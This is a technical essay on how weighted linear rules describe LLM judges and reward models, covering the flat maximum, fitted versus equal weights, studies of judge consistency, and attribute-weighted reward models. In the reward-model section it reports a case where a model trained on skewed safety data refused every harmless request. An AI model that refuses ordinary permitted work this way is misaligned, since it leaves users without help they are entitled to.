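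Rozeboom concludes more modestly that small adjustments, such as rounding to whole numbers, hardly matter once the weights are roughly right, and that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". For instance, changing the weights from 5, 3, 3 and 1 to 4, 3, 3 and 1 gives a rule that has a correlation of 0.99 with the original when the criteria are uncorrelated. A rubric writer can therefore safely give a criterion either four points or five, but it is still worth thinking about whether it deserves one point or ten.

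### How much data fitted weights need

Wainer's theorem treats the correct weights as known. In practice they have to be estimated from data, which gives equal weights another advantage, because they contain no estimation error and a few extreme cases can't distort them. Einhorn and Hogarth valued equal weights for this reason but, according to Wainer, did not support using them when a large sample showed that the true weights were unequal. Wainer disagreed because he thought even perfect weights would predict only slightly better.

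Equal weights fall short of the best linear rule by the same amount however many cases there are, while fitted weights generally get closer to it as data accumulate. The number of cases fitted weights need to beat equal weights depends heavily on how predictable the outcome is. Suppose the best weights for four uncorrelated cues are 5, 3, 3 and 1. If the best rule explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, a rough calculation gives about 45 cases, or 11 per cue, which is a little below Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 per cue. If the best rule explains 90%, about ten cases in total are enough.

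Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, found less support for equal weights than Dawes did. Newman generated artificial data with known correlations, fitted weights on one sample and tested them on another. Regression did better than equal weights except when the sample had fewer than about 50 cases and the true weights were all positive and not far apart. Newman also found that ordinary regression can give correlated cues weights that are too large or have the wrong sign. Ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero, did better.

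Newman called his exception "a very restricted class of conditions", but those conditions fairly describe a sensible rubric with only a few scored answers. They are a poor match for the data available for studying an LLM judge, because a developer can have the judge score thousands of answers, and the scores may be much more predictable than a student's grades. Equal weights are still a useful baseline for describing such a judge, but a shortage of data is seldom a good reason to try nothing else.

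### When the weights do matter

Giving a criterion the wrong sign does more damage than leaving it out. If four uncorrelated criteria all deserve the same positive weight, a rule that omits one has a correlation of 0.87 with the correct sum, while a rule that subtracts it has a correlation of 0.50. For this reason, Wainer advised against using any cue whose direction is unknown.

Leaving marks unscaled gives the criteria unintended weights. Suppose one criterion is marked out of ten, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and three others are marked yes or no, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding the raw marks gives the first criterion five times the weight of each of the others. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the total correlates at only 0.76 with an equal-weight sum of marks scaled to the same standard deviation. Yes-or-no marks can also differ in spread, depending on what share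 of answers pass.

A dominant weight, as in the 10, 1, 1, 1 row of the table, is quite plausible in medicine, where a dangerous dose can matter more than everything else in the answer. Rozeboom notes that a few weights ten times the size of the rest can raise CV to 1 or more, even if no weight is negative.

Negatively correlated criteria are the hardest problem to avoid, because choosing creates them. McClelland accepts the mathematics behind equal weights but denies that it fits most decisions. People can reject an option that is worse on every criterion without a formula, and the options that remain are each better on some criteria and worse on others. For example, test scores and grades are positively correlated among all applicants, but an admissions committee struggles over the applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other.

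For choices between options with two qualities, McClelland estimates that the correlation between the qualities is typically between −0.7 and −1. At −0.93, equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in ratings whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. At the same correlation, a rule that ignores the less important quality does better than equal weights when the larger true weight exceeds 0.58.

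Even so, a low correlation needn't lead to a bad choice. In the same example, the option ranked first under equal weights is worth 90% as much as the best one, because options close to the best are nearly as good. Reversing the two weights loses 40% of the value. McClelland suggests that ranking the criteria by importance and weighting them by rank may be accurate enough for most decisions. In one comparison of 24 cars on 11 qualities, the car ranked first under equal weights scored 59 points by an automobile club's own weights, while rank weights led to the best car, which scored 68.

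McClelland also returns to the Denver police bullets, which Dawes used as an example of equal weights succeeding. Only three of the 80 bullets the experts rated could come first under any weighted sum of stopping power and risk of injury. Equal weights ranked the compromise between the two extremes first. But if stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, the compromise was worth only 65% as much as the best bullet. Using equal weights was therefore a substantive choice that someone with firm views about stopping power could reasonably reject.

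McClelland's argument and *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* describe different situations, which is why they seem to contradict each other. An employer who hires the top third of a varied pool can use almost any sensible weights, but the choice of weights matters more when a committee picks one of five finalists, because the finalists were chosen for different strengths.

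### Different weights, similar predictions

Because of the flat maximum, a linear rule can predict a grader's scores well and still be wrong about which criteria count most. Suppose a grader gives four uncorrelated criteria equal weights. One analyst describes it with weights of 5, 3, 3 and 1, and another with 1, 3, 3 and 5. Both rules have a correlation of 0.90 with the grader's scores, but the first criterion has the most weight in one rule and the least in the other. The two rules have a correlation of only 0.64 with each other.

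Regression picks out one best set of weights, as long as no cue is an exact combination of the others. Waller's *Fungible weights in multiple regression* shows that with three or more cues, every other set of weights belongs to an infinite family with exactly the same R-squared. It takes three cues because only two directions on a flat sheet lie 25 degrees from a given one, while in three dimensions such directions form a cone. UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* describes a program that produces sets of weights whose R-squared is, for example, only 0.005 below the maximum. Waller and Jones's *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights* describes methods for finding the members of a family that least resemble the best weights.

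The problem gets worse when criteria overlap. If a judge's scores depend equally on whether an answer is complete and whether it is detailed, and these two marks have a correlation of 0.9, then a rule based only on completeness would have a correlation of 0.97 with the scores, and so would a rule based only on detail. Either rule would be good enough to predict the judge's scores on similar answers, but not on a complete answer with little detail.

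A high R-squared is therefore weak evidence about which criteria drive a grader's scores. Better evidence comes from comparing answers that differ on one criterion and match on the rest, like the pairs in the bicarbonate example. Researchers can write such answers, but the psychologists who studied real patients and students could not construct matched cases this way.

### Close answers to one prompt

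Two rules' scores can correlate over a whole dataset because the rules agree on which prompts tend to get good answers, on which answer to a given prompt is best, or both. GRPO training uses only the second kind of agreement, because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

Suppose two rules give each prompt the same average score, and these averages account for 75% of the variation in both sets of scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the rules' scores have a correlation of only 0.60, which means that the rules order about 30% of same-prompt pairs differently. Their overall correlation is still 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.90.

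Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found such a gap between a judge and a set of reference scores. GPT-5 rated four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. On these figures, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47. Picking the judge's top-rated answer achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have achieved over a random pick.

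Ties explain some of this. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg had the same judge compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Scoring the answers separately was often too coarse to show differences that direct comparison detected.

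Confusing two almost equally good answers does little harm when someone only needs to pick a good one. It matters more in GRPO, which divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation and so scales small differences to the same typical size as large ones. If 16 answers are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can reverse which of them training encourages, and training can encourage them as strongly as it would in a group where the differences are real.

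## How well linear rules predict the overall verdicts of LLM judges

Algebra can show how similar two weighted sums are, but researchers need data to tell whether a weighted sum describes a particular judge. They have to compare the judge's overall verdicts with its judgments of separate qualities, as Goldberg did with psychologists' ratings and MMPI scores. Psychologists call this policy capturing. The estimated weights may differ from the ones a judge reports using, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists three possible reasons: the judge may lack insight into how it judges, judge inconsistently, or have in mind different qualities from those the researcher measured. All three could apply to an LLM judge, so asking it for its weights is no substitute for estimating them.

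### Setting up a fair test

The same judge should mark each answer on each criterion and, in a separate request, give an overall score or pick the better of two answers. If it writes its marks and then an overall score in the same reply, it may simply add up the marks, and a good fit would then reflect the layout of the prompt.

The next step is to fit the weights on some of the answers and predict the judge's verdicts on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into five parts and hold out each in turn, so every prediction comes from weights fitted without that answer. If the judge supplies GRPO rewards, the rule should also predict which of several answers to the same prompt the judge prefers, because a good overall fit can come mostly from differences between prompts.

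An accuracy figure means little without other rules to compare it with. An equal-weight rule shows how much the fitted weights add. A rule with interactions, in which the effect of one criterion can depend on another, shows how much a plain sum misses. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard form for such a rule:

overall score = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ βⱼⱼfⱼ² + Σ βⱼₗfⱼfₗ + error

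Each f is the judge's mark on one criterion, and each β is a coefficient to estimate. The constant and the first sum make up the linear rule. The squares let a mark's effect level off or grow as the mark rises, and the products allow interactions, where the effect of one mark depends on another. In the bicarbonate example, a product of correctness and concision would describe a judge that penalises long-windedness more heavily in a wrong answer.

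The larger rule needs more data because, with ten criteria, it has 65 weights while the linear rule has ten. It always fits at least as well on the cases used for fitting, even if the judge just adds up its marks, so testing whether the interactions are real requires held-out cases.

### The ceiling on any prediction

As with human judges, the researcher has to run an LLM judge twice on the same answers to find out how well any rule could predict it. The square-root formula for numerical scores doesn't apply to choices between two answers, where the limit on prediction depends on which pairs the judge decides differently the second time.

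*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for LLM judges at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the usual randomness in a model's choice of words. If 13.6% is the chance that two runs disagree, a perfect rule could predict between 86% and 93% of single verdicts. The ceiling is 93% if the judge has the same 7% chance of departing from its usual verdict on every case. It is 86% if the judge is perfectly consistent on most cases and equally likely to give either verdict on the rest. The true ceiling is probably closer to 86%, because 28% of the questions had high flip rates.

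A repeated run can also separate randomness from systematic effects that the criteria miss. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their definitions, then converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the old ones. A judge that relied only on the definitions would have agreed with its old scores as closely as it did when the original rubric was run again. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never better than in that repeated run and was often worse. The numbering therefore had a consistent effect on some scores, and a regression on the marks would leave that effect unexplained even though it isn't noise.

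A judge's reliability figure also depends on the answers it grades. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently the items of a checklist rank answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the marks wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its marks and 0.523 for the error-free marks. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 is calculated from a single run, so it can't replace a correlation between two runs. But that correlation also falls when the answers are all about equally good, so the ceiling on a regression's fit should be estimated from the same answers as the regression.

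*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a judge's overall verdict its own marks explain, and calls this share "schematic adherence". *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* reports that it ranges from an R-squared of 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. The measure uses the higher R-squared of two rules, one linear and one with interactions, so the linear rule alone may explain less. The same work treats the unexplained part as "implicit bias", but without a repeated run, the 90% that DeepSeek's marks leave unexplained could be bias, noise or both.

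### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 21 LLM judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. The judges ranged in size from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge picked the better answer in every pair. In separate requests, it decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including clarity, verbosity, empathy and correctness of the final answer. Having more of an attribute does not necessarily make an answer better.

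Cao and colleagues asked each attribute question twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million requests. They recorded +1 if the judge pointed to answer A both times, −1 if it pointed to answer B both times, and 0 otherwise. Then they fitted a logistic regression to each judge's own overall choices. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

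The d's are the judge's attribute readings, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The rule predicts A whenever the sum in the inner brackets is positive, so it is still linear.

The main analysis excludes the two smallest judges because both favoured whichever answer came second in about 80% of attribute questions. For the other 19, the rule predicted 82.2% of held-out verdicts on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 71.8% for the worst-fitting judge to 87.0% for the best. Any two of these judges agreed on about 77% of pairs on average, so the rule predicted a judge's verdicts somewhat better than another judge did.

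The next table gives results for seven of the judges. For the "majority readings", Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's own attribute readings with the direction that most of the 19 judges chose, then refitted the weights. The last column lists the largest positive weights from the refit.

| Judge | Accuracy, own readings | Accuracy, majority readings | Largest positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
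| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.718 | 0.706 | constraint satisfaction, correctness, step correctness |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.794 | 0.806 | formatting, empathy, strategy quality |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.796 | 0.823 | strategy quality, constraint satisfaction, empathy |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.846 | 0.836 | constraint satisfaction, strategy quality, empathy |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.857 | 0.826 | calibration, strategy quality, factual accuracy |
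| Kimi-K3 | 0.858 | 0.830 | instruction adherence, strategy quality, correctness |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.870 | 0.835 | instruction adherence, strategy quality, correctness |

With majority readings, the linear rules had a mean accuracy of 82.0%, almost as high as with a judge's own readings. A developer who knew the weights in a judge's linear rule could therefore predict many of that judge's choices from other models' descriptions of the answers.

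It is hard to tell from the 82.2% accuracy whether LLM judges are more or less linear than people. If a judge chooses each answer about half the time, this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual choices, or an R-squared of 0.41. But a choice between two answers doesn't show how close the decision was. If the judge instead has an underlying preference that varies in strength, and both this preference and the weighted sum are normally distributed, their correlation is about 0.85, slightly above the average of 0.80 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for people.

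The conversion also makes the earlier R-squared figures less surprising. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model had the lowest schematic adherence, at 0.10, yet Cao and colleagues could predict 82.4% of its choices, about the average for their judges. The first conversion gives an R-squared of about 0.42 for that accuracy. The remaining gap may come from the task, the scale or the choice of criteria, since giving an overall score is different from choosing between two answers.

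The linear rule may already be close to the best accuracy possible. Cao and colleagues collected each overall verdict only once, so they can't say how often a judge would have repeated it. If their judges were as inconsistent as those in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the best possible accuracy would be between 86% and 93%, and the linear rule would achieve between 75% and 88% of the possible improvement over guessing. If their judges were more consistent, more of the rule's errors would have other causes. The readings record which answer has more of an attribute but not how much more, and a judge's verdict may depend on qualities outside the list. The judge may also combine the attributes in a way no sum can reproduce. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a good linear fit doesn't show that judges combine attributes linearly, and they report no rule with interactions between attributes.

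### Different weights, similar verdicts

The fitted weights vary widely. When they are scaled so that their average size is 1, correctness of the final answer has a mean weight of 4.3 across the judges, strategy quality 3.2, hallucination −2.2 and harmfulness −5.7. Harmfulness rarely decides a choice despite its large weight, because judges assessed it consistently in only about 13% of comparisons.

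To test whether the weights were stable, Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the pairs. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the correlation between a judge's two sets of weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. Sampling error doesn't account for the difference, because the estimates for simulated judges that all shared one set of weights had an average correlation of 0.944. Using the same majority readings for every judge didn't make the weights more alike; the average correlation was 0.575.

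Even when the weights are stable, different weights could also predict well, because attributes such as depth, detail and elaboration overlap. The weights are also less stable within single datasets, which cover only one kind of task. There, the correlation between the two halves' weights ranged from 0.19 to 0.78.

One judge's weights can predict another judge's verdicts well, even when the two judges weight attributes differently. Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B and kept the judge's own attribute readings. Accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.799. When they instead kept the judge's weights and used another judge's readings, it fell to 0.739. These accuracies were measured on the data used for fitting, but overfitting should be negligible with 50,013 pairs and only 87 weights.

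The small loss from changing the weights is what a flat maximum would produce. But the test was favourable, because the weights came from Qwen3.5-27B, whose verdicts agreed with the other judges' more than any other model's did. Weights from a more unusual judge might have been worse. The larger loss from changing the readings doesn't prove that readings matter more, because a judge's weights suit its own readings, including its tendency to leave some attributes undecided. Refitting the weights to the majority readings brought accuracy back to 0.820.

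Cao and colleagues emphasise that judges often agree about attributes but choose different winners. In one pair, a user asks for the best home workout routine. Answer A explains that it depends on the person and recommends a doctor and a trainer, while answer B lists exercises. Eight of the 19 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 with consistent readings on insight found A more insightful. Judges that agree on both points can still disagree about the winner if they weight specificity and insight differently.

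Across the whole collection, judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons for which both had consistent readings, but only 22% of possible comparisons met that condition. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each attribute instead, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5% against 76.7%). Judges that chose different winners also agreed less on some of the attributes with the largest weights, including correctness of the final answer (66%) and factual accuracy (64%). Some disagreements are therefore about whether an answer is right, and changing the weights would not resolve them.

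### Six attributes or 87

A rule with 87 weights is not simple. Cao and colleagues tested shorter rules, but these predicted each dataset's reference labels rather than the judges' overall verdicts. The labels, which mark the better answer, come from people, AI models or a benchmark's own checks. For each dataset and each of four judges, they fitted 87 weights to the labels, kept the six attributes with the largest weights, and fitted those six again. They also wrote the same six attributes into a rubric and asked the judge for a new overall verdict.

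The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels. The last two columns show how well a linear rule predicted the judge's own verdicts from its original attribute readings, before and after the judge received the rubric. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Judge alone | Six weights | 87 weights | Judge with rubric | Predictable before rubric | Predictable after rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
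| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 77.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 84.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

Using six weights gave 70% to 87% of the improvement from using 87. This fits Dawes's advice to find the right variables and then add them, though the six could differ between datasets and finding them took thousands of labels. The result doesn't show that six attributes would predict a judge's own verdicts equally well.

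A few attributes may also matter most for the judges' own choices, though the evidence is indirect. Two judges chose different winners 6.1% of the time when they had consistent readings on at least seven of the ten most heavily weighted attributes and agreed on all of those. They chose different winners 7.5% of the time when they agreed on at least 40 of the full 87 attributes. This comparison is only suggestive, because pairs of answers that differ clearly on seven important attributes may be easy to judge.

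With the rubric, every judge agreed more with the labels but became harder to predict with a linear rule. Many developers would expect a rubric to make judges easier to predict, since it specifies what to look for. One possible reason for the drop is that Cao and colleagues collected the attribute readings before the judges saw the rubric. A rubric that defines correctness more precisely may change which answer a judge considers correct. The old readings would then predict the judge's verdicts less well, even if those verdicts were a perfectly linear function of the new readings. Cao and colleagues suggest asking the attribute questions again with the rubric in the prompt, which would separate a change in readings from a change in weights.

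Weights fitted to the labels in one dataset may also fail in another because an attribute's sign can change. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset labelled by an AI model, but 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness. Choosing the more concise answer matched it 34% and 78% of the time, respectively. Dawes required each cue to have a known sign, but the sign of verbosity changes across these datasets. Correctness predicted the preferred answer in all 17 datasets.

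Fixed weights also agreed with the labels less often than fine-tuned judges did in three of four cases when Cao and colleagues used all the labels. Fine-tuning means training the judge further on the labelled examples. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B reached 73.5% agreement, compared with 71.6% for the 87 weights. Fine-tuning can change both how a judge reads an answer and how it combines the attributes, so this result doesn't show which change explains the improvement over the linear rule. With 256 labels per dataset, the weighted rule did better than fine-tuning for all four judges.

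### Judges with a marking scheme

The judges in *JudgeProfile* gave their original verdicts without a marking scheme, so they could use any criteria to choose the better answer.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, instead had judges mark exam answers against an official scheme. Six model configurations (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times.

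Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores and differences between judges for 0.2%. Six more expensive configurations gave nearly the same scores. With agreement this close, a rule that predicts one judge's scores would also predict the others'. However, the 95.6% includes differences between questions, which GRPO does not use.

Lin's results are little help in judging how criteria should be weighted, because only six of the 24 questions had more than one criterion to combine. On twelve questions, Lin also removed the criteria and left the judges with the official answer where one existed. The intraclass correlation, which measures how far scores depend on the answer being graded rather than on the judge, hardly changed (0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 without the criteria). It fell to 0.628 when Lin removed the official answer too. The judges seem to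 have agreed because they could check answers against the official one, with the criteria adding little.

In the same experiment, the reliability ceiling depended heavily on how much scores varied between answers. Repeated gradings were identical 73% of the time, and a judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where scores for different answers had a standard deviation of about 0.22, this noise would limit any prediction to a correlation of about 0.98. On the six questions without published criteria, the standard deviation between answers was only 0.043. The same noise would have lowered the ceiling there to about 0.65, although the judges were more consistent than usual on those questions.

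Other studies find larger differences between judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as right or wrong. Changing the model rarely affected accuracy but shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. If a lenient judge adds the same amount to every score, only the constant in the linear rule changes, and GRPO subtracts it. With yes-or-no marks, leniency determines which borderline answers pass, which can change how answers rank. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Lin's judges showed a similar ratio, but their disagreements were small both within and across families.

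Close agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct. No human graded Lin's answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed more with one another than with the reference labels on all seven sets of criteria that used graded scales.

### Recovering human markers' points

Rao and Callison-Burch's regression on human markers' scores fitted three of the four chemistry questions almost perfectly. On the fourth, about the bonding orbitals in the molecule methanimine, R-squared was only 0.542, but the recovered weights were still 1.00 or 2.00 for every criterion.

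Rao and Callison-Burch found two causes of the drop. Teaching assistants had given 13 students the full nine points without ticking any of the criteria, apparently because they judged the whole answer correct. They had also adjusted the totals of 51 of the 298 answers by one or two points. The 13 answers could probably explain most of the drop. A rule that adds up the ticked criteria predicts zero for each of them, and a rough calculation from the published spread of scores shows that 13 errors of nine points would reduce R-squared to about 0.5 even if every other prediction were perfect.

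A low R-squared can therefore come from a few cases that the markers handled differently, even when the weights are right for the other 96%. It makes sense to check the largest errors before concluding that an LLM judge isn't linear.

Equal weights would have approximated the official total well on these questions, because most criteria were worth one point and the others two. If the criteria were uncorrelated and had the same spread, an equal-weight sum would correlate with the official total at between 0.94 and 0.96 on each question.

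### The missing equal-weight baseline

None of these studies reports how well equal weights predict an LLM judge's own overall scores from its own rubric marks. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) comes close by keeping the criterion marks fixed and varying only how it combines them, but it compares the results with reference labels. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) addresses a different question, using the lens model to compare the weights of organisations and language models.

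The weights in *JudgeProfile* allow a rough guess at how closely an equal-weight rule would match the fitted one. If the 87 attributes were uncorrelated and the equal-weight rule had the right sign for each, the average size of each weight across judges implies that the two rules would have a correlation of roughly 0.8 and choose different answers in about one pair in five. A single judge's weights are more uneven than the average, which would lower the correlation, and overlap between attributes could raise or lower it. The right signs are also hard to know in practice. Few people could say in advance whether a judge rewards formality or abstraction, and an equal-weight rule gives a wrong sign on a trivial attribute as much influence as correctness. A fairer test would use a short rubric whose criteria all have an obvious direction.

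The signs of a rule's weights also can't be chosen by what ought to predict the truth. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the lens model equation to language models that judged who had written short messages. Most of the models with further training after pretraining weighted the cues in the opposite direction to their real validity, and the matching index G was as low as −0.61. A rule with signs chosen this way would have predicted who wrote the messages better than it predicted those models' judgments.

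Cao and colleagues' data already contain everything needed for an equal-weight rule and a rule with interactions. The data lack a second overall verdict from each judge on each pair, with the pair in the same order as before. Collecting these verdicts would take about 1.05 million requests, 0.6% of the number they made for the attribute readings.

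## Reward models that combine attributes by weights

A developer can ask an LLM judge which of two answers is clearer or more accurate, but a trained reward model returns only a score. No one specifies how much correctness or politeness should count toward that score. The model learns its weights from comparisons in which a person or another model marked the better answer.

Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that converts the gap between two rewards into a probability:

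probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If answer A's reward is one point higher than answer B's, the predicted chance that people choose A is 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer people chose (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). If people mostly chose longer answers, a higher reward for length reduces this loss, whether or not they chose them for their length.

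A reward model's final step is usually a weighted sum. In the Skywork reward model that *reward-lens* (2026) examines, the last layer combines 4,096 internal numbers into one score. The score is therefore a linear function of these numbers, but none of them is a named attribute. The score gap between two answers reaches half its final size only about 90% of the way through the model's 32 layers, so most of the computation that separates the answers happens in the nonlinear layers that produce the numbers.

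The learned weights can depend on accidental imbalances in the data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which annotators had ranked answers to both dangerous and harmless requests. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal ranked as bad, and good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. These safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set, yet the language model trained on its rewards refused every harmless request in the test. The team had to add bad refusals by hand and retrain the reward model.

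### Five attributes with fixed weights

In 2024 several groups tried to make the weights visible by having the reward model score named attributes first. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 21,362 answers on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. It trained two models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, to predict the ratings, and combined the predictions with fixed weights. The last column below multiplies each weight of the 70B model by the standard deviation of the human ratings to put the weights on a common scale.

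| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model | Standard deviation of ratings | 70B weight, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

Verbosity has a negative weight in both models, so among answers with the same scores on the other four attributes, the rule prefers the shorter one. The annotators' ratings don't show this preference, since verbosity had a correlation of 0.06 with helpfulness. The negative weight came from a search for the weights that did best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rule that gave all five attributes equal positive weights would have rewarded length.

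With these weights, the 70B model scored 88.8% on RewardBench and the 340B model scored 92.0%, the highest score on the benchmark in June 2024. The score is how often the model picks the better answer, averaged over four categories of pairs. Choosing the weights on the same benchmark inflates these scores, though probably not by much, because there were only five weights.

Before rescaling, the 70B model's weights range in size from 0.40 to 0.80. On the common scale, correctness counts more than three times as much as coherence or verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the human ratings, so they act almost as one attribute with a weight of about 1.8. This calculation assumes that the model's predictions vary as much as people's ratings do.

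For training, Wang, Dong and colleagues dropped complexity and verbosity and used a shorter rule:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

On the human ratings, this score must correlate at least 0.95 with helpfulness alone. The published figures don't include the correlation between correctness and coherence, but the bound holds whatever that correlation is. The flat maximum therefore suggests that the other attributes could be left out with little loss.

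Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested a similar idea a few months later with a newer 70B model. Training it on all five attributes gave 92.4% on RewardBench, and training it on helpfulness alone gave 93.0%. Three Bradley-Terry models, trained from scratch on preferences between the same answers, scored between 91.5% and 92.7%. Accuracy was therefore about the same whether the model was trained on all five attributes, on helpfulness alone, or on preferences. The best model scored 94.1% and was trained first to predict helpfulness and then on the preferences.

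One weight is enough here partly because helpfulness is close to an overall verdict. When people compared two answers directly, the strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The rule "helpfulness × 1" predicts well but hardly explains what the grader rewards, because a 70-billion-parameter model still has to produce the helpfulness rating. The ratings were also coarse, since people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Landesberg found the same problem with ties in an LLM judge.

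### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights treat a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for help with algebra alike. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily for the first and hardly at all for the second. Their reward model, ArmoRM, scores an answer on 19 attributes, and a small network called a gate sets the weights from the prompt:

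reward = g₁(prompt) × s₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × s₁₉

The gate weights, g, are never negative and always add to 1. Most of the 19 scores rose with length, and positive weights would pass that bias on. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score, s, had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. As a result, length can count against an answer even though no gate weight is negative.

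The gate's only input is the prompt, so all the answers in a GRPO group would get the same weights. Within a group, ArmoRM is therefore exactly a linear rule over its 19 scores. A linear regression that pooled many prompts could still fit poorly, because it would average over different sets of weights.

ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes a fifth category at half weight. The Bradley-Terry model it was built from scored 83.6, and the HelpSteer2 model, with 340 billion parameters, scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's improvement over the Bradley-Terry model came in reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and hard chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8), while its score on easier chat was lower (96.9, down from 99.4).

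Prompt-dependent weights are not the only possible source of ArmoRM's gain. ArmoRM also learned from attribute ratings in eight datasets, corrected for verbosity, and trained its gate on ten sets of preferences. A fair test would keep the 19 scores and compare the gate with one fixed set of weights. An ordinary reward model can also adapt to the prompt without a gate. It computes its internal values from the prompt and answer together, so a fixed weight can multiply a value that represents whether the answer is unsafe given the request.

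The newer *AdaJudge* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptive weights, and its gains are smaller. It keeps a reward model's internal representations fixed and compares three fixed ways of summarising them against a mix of summaries whose weights change with the input. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the adaptive mix scored 70.8% and the best fixed summary 69.5%. All of the gain came from the hardest comparisons, where accuracy rose from 38.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on the easiest fell by about one point. The summaries don't correspond to named attributes such as safety, so the result is only weak evidence about weighting those attributes.

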